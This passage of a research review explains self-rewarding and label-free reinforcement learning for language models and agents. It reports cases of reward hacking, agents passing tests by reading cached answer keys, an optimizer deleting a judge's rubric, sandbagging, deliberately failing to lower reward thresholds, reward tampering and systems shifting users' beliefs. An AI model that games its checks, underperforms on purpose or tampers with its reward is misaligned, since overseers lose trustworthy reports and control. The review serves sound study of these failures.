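If half the problems lean towards A at p = 0.6 and half lean towards B at p = 0.4, their pushes of +0.048 and −0.048 cancel, and v does not change. If chance then moves the two values of p to 0.61 and 0.41, the pushes become +0.052 and −0.044, an average of +0.004 towards A. This moves v further towards A, which increases the imbalance again.

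This feedback works only while the model is undecided, with a probability below about 0.79 for the preferred answer (and above about 0.21 for the other). For problems at 0.9 and 0.1, a shift to 0.91 and 0.11 produces an average push of about −0.005, which opposes the shift.

Training is therefore a race. Each problem has to become confident before the shared preference grows large enough to flip it. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the signal and stays undecided for longer, but the shared preference grows just as fast. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

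N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, a is the initial confidence as a logit, and F(a) is the average push at that confidence. F\* is the push at the dividing line, about 0.096.

For example, take λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, so that the model prefers one answer with a probability of 62%. The logarithm in the denominator is then 0.514. Ding's simulations put the numerator at about 2.6, which gives a critical size of roughly 510. Simulating this case directly gave 536. Halving λ would quadruple the critical size to over 2,000. (The similarity to He and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence, because Ding was free to choose λ.)

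Above the critical size, the simulated model gave every problem the same answer. Its voting reward went to 1 and its accuracy dropped from 80% to 50%. Also as predicted, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled the critical size, and models that started beyond the dividing line never flipped an answer, even after ten times as much training.

A simulation of the theory's own equations should agree with the theory, so Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. In one set of conditions, none of the 6 runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all 6 did with 512 or more.

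The best evidence comes from a second design that removed the shared preference. It ran the network on the digits, then with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. None of its 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs collapsed when Ding added a strong shared preference back in.

The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. In 71% of cases, it correctly predicted from measurements taken before training whether most runs would collapse, but always predicting a collapse would have been correct in 73%. One network that the theory predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes some of the theory's other errors to changes in the couplings between problems during training, but the couplings changed much less in this network, and the cause of its collapses remains unclear. Ding did not test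 a pretrained language model, so the explanation of He and colleagues' threshold is still a hypothesis. The theory also cannot represent failures such as repetition, because its problems have answers but no text.

Ding also tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs of one network collapsed. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to around chance. The network answered A and B about equally often, following some arbitrary rule.

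### Repairing the vote

Several replies to TTRL try to catch bad votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote discards the information in the minority answers, so that 33–31 and 64–0 results, for instance, lead to the same kind of label. Wang and colleagues make the updates more cautious when the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the strongest label-free alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons.

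*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the votes on each problem and how often the leading answer has recently changed. It aims to intervene before the correct answer disappears from the samples. For confidence rewards, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether raising average self-certainty leads to lasting gains, and instead compares responses at several levels of certainty to decide which to reward.

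These methods can distinguish a weak or unstable majority from a strong, stable one. But if 95% of responses agree and the most common answer hasn't changed for 50 steps, the measures of agreement and stability look the same whether that answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores some of that supervision by using external tools to check answers. It describes the same loop, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and then gets a larger share of the next vote. The tool checks mean that a verified minority answer can win.

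## Models that grade their own answers

An outside tool can check a sum or run a program, but no such tool can check a cover letter or an explanation of tax law. Choosing the most common answer by vote doesn't work for these tasks either, because two good letters are rarely identical. A language model can still read a letter and grade it, so several methods have a model write answers, score them against written instructions, and train on its own scores.

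### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the basic loop. Their scoring instructions are a rubric, a list of criteria, worth up to five points. An answer earns one point for relevance and one each for covering most of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organized, and showing expert knowledge. They started with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated these steps:

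1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the pair if they tie.
5. The model trains on the pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

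loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the winning answer and l the losing one. π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy, β is a scaling constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The scores are used only to pick the winner and don't appear in the formula, so a pair scored 4.7 and 4.3 counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 1.

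The first of the three rounds was ordinary training on human data. It used 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept those whose ranking of the answers matched a human ranking. Only the second and third rounds used the model's own scores:

| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
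|---|---|---|---|
| 1: human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2: self-scored pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3: self-scored pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The judge improved slightly without any new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better.

The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 picked the winners. Language models that judge answers tend to favour long ones, and the answers more than doubled in length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. But the gains were small in maths and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% after the first round to 57.7% after the third. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.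 They expected the gains to level off, and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup.

People and other models still heavily influenced the result. Claude 2, a model from another company, compared saved versions of the model during training to help decide when to stop. When the researchers replaced the rubric's additive points with a multiple-choice list of quality levels, the same starting model's agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. A rubric is easier to write than a formula for a good letter, but it still specifies the goal, and a small change in wording can change the reward.

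### Training the judge as well

If training improves a model's answers but not its grading, the model may soon be unable to distinguish better answers from worse ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the same model a third role, as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own gradings and picks the more accurate one. The model writes seven answers per prompt and grades each one 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compares pairs of gradings, in both orders, for the answer whose grades vary most. Training then teaches the model to prefer the winning grading.

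The paper's method is also meant to stop answers from growing longer. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8. With the setting used in the last round, answers that score at least 4.4 count as equally good. The shortest of these becomes the winner, and the longest answer near the bottom of the range becomes the loser.

After four rounds of training with a meta-judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the test that corrects for length. Self-rewarding training with the same length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On a harder set of questions, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4 models judged both tests.

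The meta-judge became biased toward higher scores. It chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. After two rounds of training on these choices, the average score the judge gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7, even though the answers in this test all came from the original Llama model and so hadn't improved. The meta-judge also increasingly chose whichever grading came first. The last two rounds trained the model only on answering, not on judging.

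If the judge added half a point to every answer's score, the same answers would win and training would be unaffected, much as a baseline leaves the goal unchanged. But the scale stops at 5, so as scores approach the maximum, good and excellent answers get nearly the same score and the pairs carry less information. The trained judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions specified whole points.

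In later work, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model compare individual steps of its mathematical reasoning and trains it on pairs of steps. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a model whose reward is the log-probability of its own response. This is one of the confidence rewards from the previous section, so the guarantees don't directly cover a model that grades with a rubric. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies models that are confidently wrong and over-reward their own mistakes. It traces the problem partly to an imbalance in which the model rewards wrong answers too much and correct ones too little.

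### When checking is easier than producing

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognize a solution. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 7 and 9 and a target of 32, one solution is (7 + 9) × 2. Three numbers, each used once with the four basic operations, give 192 expressions to try, and four numbers give 7,680 (counting equivalents such as 7 + 9 and 9 + 7 separately). Checking a proposed expression takes only two or three operations. He et al. also note that finding an integral is hard but testing one at a few points is easy, and that running a program against tests is much easier than writing it.

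This difference gives self-checking an advantage over voting. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A vote will usually reward the wrong answer. If the model instead checks each attempt separately, and approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, a correct attempt gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.2. Training then favours the correct answer even though it is less common.

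If a model that grades its own answers finds one kind of wrong answer that its checker approves 95% of the time, that answer earns more reward than the correct one. A test suite or proof checker doesn't become more lenient as the model changes. He and colleagues group self-checking with these tools because it also relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one, but the verdict is still the model's own judgment rather than an outside signal.

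The researchers tested self-checking on 4,000 Countdown puzzles with two base models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote a solution and then answered a second prompt about whether it was correct. Both models did much better on new puzzles with this self-checking reward than with the average log-probability of the response, one of the rewards that had led to repetition in their earlier experiments.

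The accuracy of the rewards fell at around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. He et al. interpret the dip as the model trying to exploit its own checker. The share of truly correct solutions kept rising throughout, so the exploitation did not dominate training.

An accuracy above 50% is a weak result in itself, because a checker that approved everything would reach it if the model solved more than half the puzzles. But such a checker would give every attempt the same reward and teach the model nothing, so this one must have told some good solutions from bad ones. The description of the experiment also mentions a ground-truth scoring function but doesn't make clear where it was used. It was probably used for measurement, because rewards based on it would have been 100% accurate.

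The smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried. An instruction-trained version learned with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is also close to the most favourable test case, because checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic.

### A proof checker trained on expert grades

Proofs written in ordinary language are much harder to check, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step, and a reader may have to understand all of it to notice. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The team therefore trained a checker, called a verifier, and then used its scores as a reward.

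Mathematicians first graded a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier had to list a proof's problems and then give a grade. Its reward was

1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|

provided that it used the required format. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade and invent the flaws. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second checker on those grades to decide whether the listed flaws were real and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this second score raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker, without making its grades less accurate.

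The proof-writing model started as a copy of the verifier. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find mistakes. The researchers therefore rewarded it for honest assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The verifier supplies the proof grade. The second term depends on how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's, and on whether its analysis is sound. With a sound analysis, a complete proof that the model also grades as complete earns 1. If a proof is worthless, the model earns 0.24 for grading it as worthless and 0 for grading it as complete. The model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before finishing.

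As the proofs got better, their mistakes got harder for people to find. In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs without human graders. It analysed each proof many times and checked every reported flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks. But if the verifier misses a mistake in every analysis, its next round of training includes the flawed proof as an example of a correct one.

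For the final test, mathematicians graded the model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For these results, the model wrote at least 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The paper also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but the model's own verifier graded that comparison, so the competition results are better evidence.

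### Favouring one's own text

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own text higher than equally good text from other sources. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

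Self-preference of this kind matters a lot when a model judges its own answers against those of other models, but less in a self-rewarding loop, where all the answers to a prompt come from the same model and a bonus for familiar text would raise all their scores alike. The loop is more vulnerable to biases that favor some of the model's answers over others, such as a bias toward length or a confident tone, because training can then produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

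This can happen without any change to the model's weights. In 2024, Jane Pan and colleagues had a language model revise essays repeatedly in response to its own feedback and scores. The model's scores rose, but human ratings of the essays did not.

### An optimizer that deleted the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running self-improving agents, mostly on contracts and compliance documents. To improve these agents, one model proposes a rewritten prompt, and the system tests it and keeps it if the score goes up.

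In an early prototype, an optimizer edited a judge's prompt to make its ratings of computer code agree better with reference ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 wherever it found none. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, and the system adopted the empty prompt as an improvement.

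In another case, agents passed 100% of their tests by reading answer keys the system had cached. Their true success rate was 68%. A better judge wouldn't have caught this, since the copied answers were correct. The remedy was to run the agents in an environment without the answer keys.

In a third failure, the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to make the system agree with an incorrect reference label. Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric over six rounds, but progress stalled. Only a fixed order for the judge's output gave a reliable gain.

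Wahi still uses a language model as a judge, because no mechanical rule can decide whether a new instruction is sensible. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes a change, and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply it. Mechanical checks can reject a change that the judge has approved, and the judge can't overrule them. The system also plants some test cases that no agent could pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

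The evidence comes from one production system, without a controlled comparison. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores rated the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this is the same kind of reliance on a model that the paper argues against.

### Sixty runs without a rubric

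In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the rubric altogether. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, its welfare, AI risk and moral dilemmas. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and then chose a reward from 0 to 9 for each one, which GRPO used in training. The model also earned a reward for naming a valid number, regardless of how high it was.

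In 30 runs, the follow-up question only asked what reward the model would give its answer. In the other 30, it told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

After training, the models behaved very differently from one another. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, while others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. When asked who they were, trained models gave answers ranging from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China, whereas the original model always identified itself correctly. Some learned to praise their own work instead of answering, with lines such as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

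Self-praise is easy to explain because the grader reads it along with the answer, but the variety between runs is harder to explain. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from 16 answers that all get a 9. The original model already tended to give 9s, choosing that rating in 42 of the 71 cases where it named a single number for its own answers. Training therefore depended on whatever differences remained between the ratings. With no rubric or correct answer to make the runs converge again, small chance differences early in training could have grown into different personalities.

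Zhong calls the experiment mostly "a toy project" and says that most design choices weren't tested separately, so it is unclear how much of the variety came from the self-chosen rewards and how much from the model's small size, the unusual prompts or the training settings. Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious. Afterwards, many versions said that they had feelings or were conscious, but these claims are hard to interpret because many of those versions had also started answering "Yes" to almost any question.

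## When an agent can influence its own standard of reward

The models in Zhong's experiment chose their own rewards directly, but an agent can also influence its standard of reward indirectly. A performance threshold depends on the agent's earlier returns, and a reward function learned from people's answers can depend on whom the agent asks. An agent that plans far enough ahead may get more reward by changing the standard than by doing the task better.

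### Finding out the goal or choosing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child will get a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

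A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment. The agent can then affect how much it finds out, but not what the right reward function is. A process is riggable if the agent's policy changes which reward function it should expect to end up with. The same child can be in either situation, depending on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
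|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first case, the right career is already settled and either parent can reveal it. In the third, the child determines its own career by choosing which parent to ask, and it will ask the mother because 10 is more than 1.

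The second case lies in between. If the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its career, so the process does more than uncover a fact. But the child doesn't know what either parent would say, and its expected reward is 5.5 whichever one it asks, so it can't steer the result.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if it wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the reward functions for the two colors, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

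A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower under every possible reward function. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it pursues. In the third case, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both reward functions: a committed banker would get 10 instead of 9, and a committed doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

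### Pointless questions and avoided questions

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one square above the start and a stethoscope one square below it. The father stands one square to the left of the start and the mother two squares to the right. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. An agent that reaches either object without first asking a parent gets the average of the two reward functions.

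A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A second agent used a remedy that the researchers call counterfactual. Its reward function was the one it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, which in this grid meant walking straight to the mother. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and trained both agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times per setting:

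| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because the money becomes worth 10 only if the agent asks her. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

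The second row shows the opposite behaviour. If the standard agent asked either parent, it would become a doctor and could earn at most 1. It therefore asks nobody and takes the money, for a nominal reward of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and in those cases it fetches the wrong object.

Suppose an agent must maximize whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. The remedy is to have it maximize the function that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, because nothing the agent puts in the envelope can change that function.

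This remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent runs will be riggable, so making one uninfluenceable takes a great deal of work in advance. If people correct the agent in response to something it has just done, the correction may not count, because they would not have made it under the default policy.

### Failing on purpose to lower the threshold

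A performance threshold is riggable because the agent's policy helps set the threshold used in its next reward function. Whether the agent can gain from this depends on the reward formula. Suppose an agent gets the best possible return, M, in every episode, so its threshold is also M. It plans across episodes and considers getting a return of only M − d in one of them. The results below are calculated from the reward formulas.

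**Return minus a running average.** This is SIBRE's rule when all the reward comes at the end. Steady play earns M − M = 0 per episode. A single failure has these effects:

1. The failed episode returns M − d and earns −d.
2. The threshold falls by βd, where β is its step size.
3. The next episode returns M and earns βd.
4. The gap between M and the threshold then shrinks by a factor of 1 − β per episode, so the following episodes earn β(1 − β)d, β(1 − β)²d and so on.

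The rewards after the failure add up to

βd[1 + (1 − β) + (1 − β)² + …] = βd/β = d

The agent recovers exactly what it lost, but only over infinitely many episodes without discounting. With M = 10, d = 4 and β = 0.1, it loses 4 and then earns 0.4, 0.36, 0.324 and so on. After 20 episodes it has recovered 3.51. If it discounts each successive episode by a further factor of 0.99, all its later gains total only 3.63, so failing is a net loss.

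More elaborate patterns of failure don't help either. Since the threshold moves by β(G − ρ), each reward equals the change in the threshold divided by β. Without discounting, the total over any number of episodes is therefore

(last threshold − first threshold)/β

The first threshold is M and no later one can exceed it, so the total can't be more than 0. The terms of the sum cancel as the potentials do in reward shaping.

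**Only improvements are rewarded.** If the reward is instead max(0, G − ρ), the failed episode earns 0 rather than −d, the same as steady play would have earned. The later rewards are unchanged, so the agent gains up to d. It doesn't need to look far ahead, because failing doesn't reduce its reward and the next episode earns βd.

The agent can also do this repeatedly. If it alternates between returns of 10 and 6, the threshold settles into a cycle in which the agent gets a reward of d/(2 − β), or about 2.11, for every good episode. Its reward then averages 1.05 per episode, compared with 0 for steady play, while its average return falls from 10 to 8. A threshold equal to the agent's best return so far would prevent this because it can never fall.

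**Win or lose.** The third rule is Ranked Reward with the threshold at the median of recent scores. Under Laterre and colleagues' random tie-breaking, an agent that always gets its usual score averages 0. Suppose that the agent instead fails 51% of its games, always with the same low score, and spaces the failures evenly. More than half of its record then consists of the low score, which becomes the threshold. The good games beat it and the failures tie with it:

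0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 = 0.49 per game

The agent loses reward before it reaches this state. With a record of 250 games, it has to add 126 failures, at −1 each, before the median drops. Recovering that loss at 0.49 per game takes about 257 more games, so only an agent that plans hundreds of games ahead would start. An agent that fails at random also needs a margin of extra failures to keep the threshold low. At a failure rate of 60%, the threshold almost always stays low and the average reward is about 0.40.

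With a higher percentile, the agent gains less by failing on purpose. At the 75th percentile, it has to fail more than three-quarters of its games and its reward averages less than 0.25. Ranked Reward's exception for perfect scores also removes the reason to fail, so the calculation applies only to tasks where nobody knows the best possible score.

### Would training produce such an agent?

Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to fail for the sake of later episodes, because it credits the actions in an episode only with that episode's rewards. A deliberate failure therefore receives −d, 0 or −1, depending on the rule, while the resulting gains are credited to actions in later episodes. Under all three rules, a higher return never earns less than a lower one at any given threshold, so a lowered threshold makes success more attractive in the next episode.

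This protection can disappear when something else in the training setup changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
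|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 off the next one. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent's objective counts only the current round's reward, and it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for a better situation later, as an agent would if it lowered its threshold.

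With a simple policy gradient method, agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the learning settings. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though the reward and discount rate had not changed.

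Cooperation emerges partly because an outer loop can optimize over a longer period than the agents do. A different outer loop, which maximized total reward over several rounds, also produced cooperation, but not when the period was a single round. Population-based training led to cooperation even with an interval of one round. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher reward when the outer loop compares agents.

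That correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. In 3 of 5 runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Most of its cooperation followed earlier cooperation, and much of its defection followed earlier defection, so its estimates for the two actions stayed close.

The same kind of selection could favour a lowered threshold. Suppose an outer loop compares agents by their recent rewards under the improvements-only rule. An agent that always returns 10 earns 0, while one that alternates between 10 and 6 earns 1.05 per episode. The outer loop would copy the alternating agent, even if no agent had planned this. Comparing raw returns would avoid the problem. The two-level methods for learning a reward function already do something similar, because their outer loop uses a fixed task measure.

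Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's sacrifice benefits another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with few agents and short intervals.

The remedy, context swapping, failed in a simulated news service where a program predicted which articles users would click. The simulation assumed that seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and that users left if the top article didn't interest them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but even with context swapping, it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster.

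### Training across several attempts

Some newer methods reward effects on later episodes deliberately. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a language model up to three attempts at the same task and let it write notes after each failure. The return for an action in the first attempt includes the rewards of the second, multiplied by 0.6, and those of the third, multiplied by 0.36. Their method is called LaMer. These are its success rates and those of the strongest ordinary method, GiGPO:

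| Task | First attempt, GiGPO | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, GiGPO | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, LaMer did worse at first and much better by the third attempt. The researchers attribute this to exploration, and LaMer's agents also tried a wider variety of action sequences than agents with ordinary training. This kind of training can produce agents that accept worse early results in order to do better later. LaMer has no threshold for the agent to lower, and a trial ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so failing on purpose would only delay the reward. But if designers combined training across episodes with an improvements-only reward, even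 a discount of 0.6 would make failing worthwhile. In the earlier example with d = 4, one failure would be worth about 0.52.

The comparison can also take place within a single episode, as when ReflexiCoder earns reward for improving on its own first draft. Ordinary training can then reinforce a bad first draft for the improvement that follows, unless other parts of the reward outweigh the reward for improvement.

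A longer planning horizon makes it easier to recover an initial loss of reward. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, a theoretical study from 2025, an agent can give up reward during an evaluation so that it survives to earn more afterwards. The agent becomes more willing to do this as the period after the evaluation gets longer.

But a short planning horizon doesn't remove every reason to influence the standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses systems that can change the preferences of the people who judge them. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, whose first reaction is worth −100. Afterwards he believes in them, and each new one is worth +100, so the system gains overall if it plans at least three steps ahead. Clickbait, by contrast, earns more clicks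 at once but erodes trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further avoids it.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that lowers its threshold works through the rule that designers gave it. A more capable agent might change the rule itself or the information that feeds it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call both reward tampering and treat them separately:

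- In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that updates the program.
- In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

They illustrate the first kind with a grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent does best by setting both to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area.

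The proposed design principle is to judge every plan by the reward function that the agent has now. At time k, a standard agent maximizes the first of these sums, and an agent that follows the principle maximizes the second:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state at a future time t, Θₜ is the reward function that will be in place then, and Θₖ is the current one. If the current function penalizes diamonds, a plan to make them valuable and then collect them scores badly because the agent still counts them at −1.

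The principle does not specify what the agent assumes about its own future behaviour. If the agent expects a changed reward function to change its later actions, it will protect the current function, so in the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it would always follow the current function, it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It passes the user on its way, gets the corrected function and collects diamonds. The second design is useful when people may need to correct the reward function, and the first when the function is already good and needs protection from accidental changes.

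Everitt and colleagues state the conditions under which this works. The reward function may affect the world only through the agent's actions. For instance, other people must not be able to inspect it and decide on that basis whether to cooperate. It must also assign rewards to states of the world, with no extra reward for having a particular reward function. For the agent that protects its function, the function must also not carry information about how the world works.

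The principle would also remove the gain from lowering a threshold, because the agent judges later returns against the current threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent considers falling 4 short once. Under return minus a running average, the failure scores −4 and every later return of 10 scores 0. Under the win-or-lose rule, the failure scores −1 and the later games still tie. Under the improvements-only rule, failing and not failing are both worth 0, so the agent has no reason to fail but also no reason to avoid it.

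Input tampering needs a different remedy because an unchanged reward function can still receive false data. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. One proposal is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. The agent knows it taped up the pictures, so it needn't believe there are extra diamonds. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

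### A test with learning agents

These arguments concern agents that plan with an explicit reward function. Most deep reinforcement learning agents instead learn from whatever rewards arrive, so a tampered reward changes their values as soon as they train on it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the principle to such agents. Their method, MCVL, checks new experiences before the agent learns from them:

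1. The agent receives a reward. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience and trains as usual.
2. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it.
3. The agent's current reward model and value function score the behaviour of both copies.
4. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

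In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth +10. A copy that trains on this reward starts collecting rocks. The current reward model still rates rocks as bad, so the copy gets a low score and the agent discards the experience.

The researchers tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots with added loopholes, such as a hidden button worth 50 points. The ordinary agents exploited the loopholes, while those with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The copies had to be trained for long enough. Checking after a single training step didn't work reliably, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value function and reward model already scored the loophole highly.

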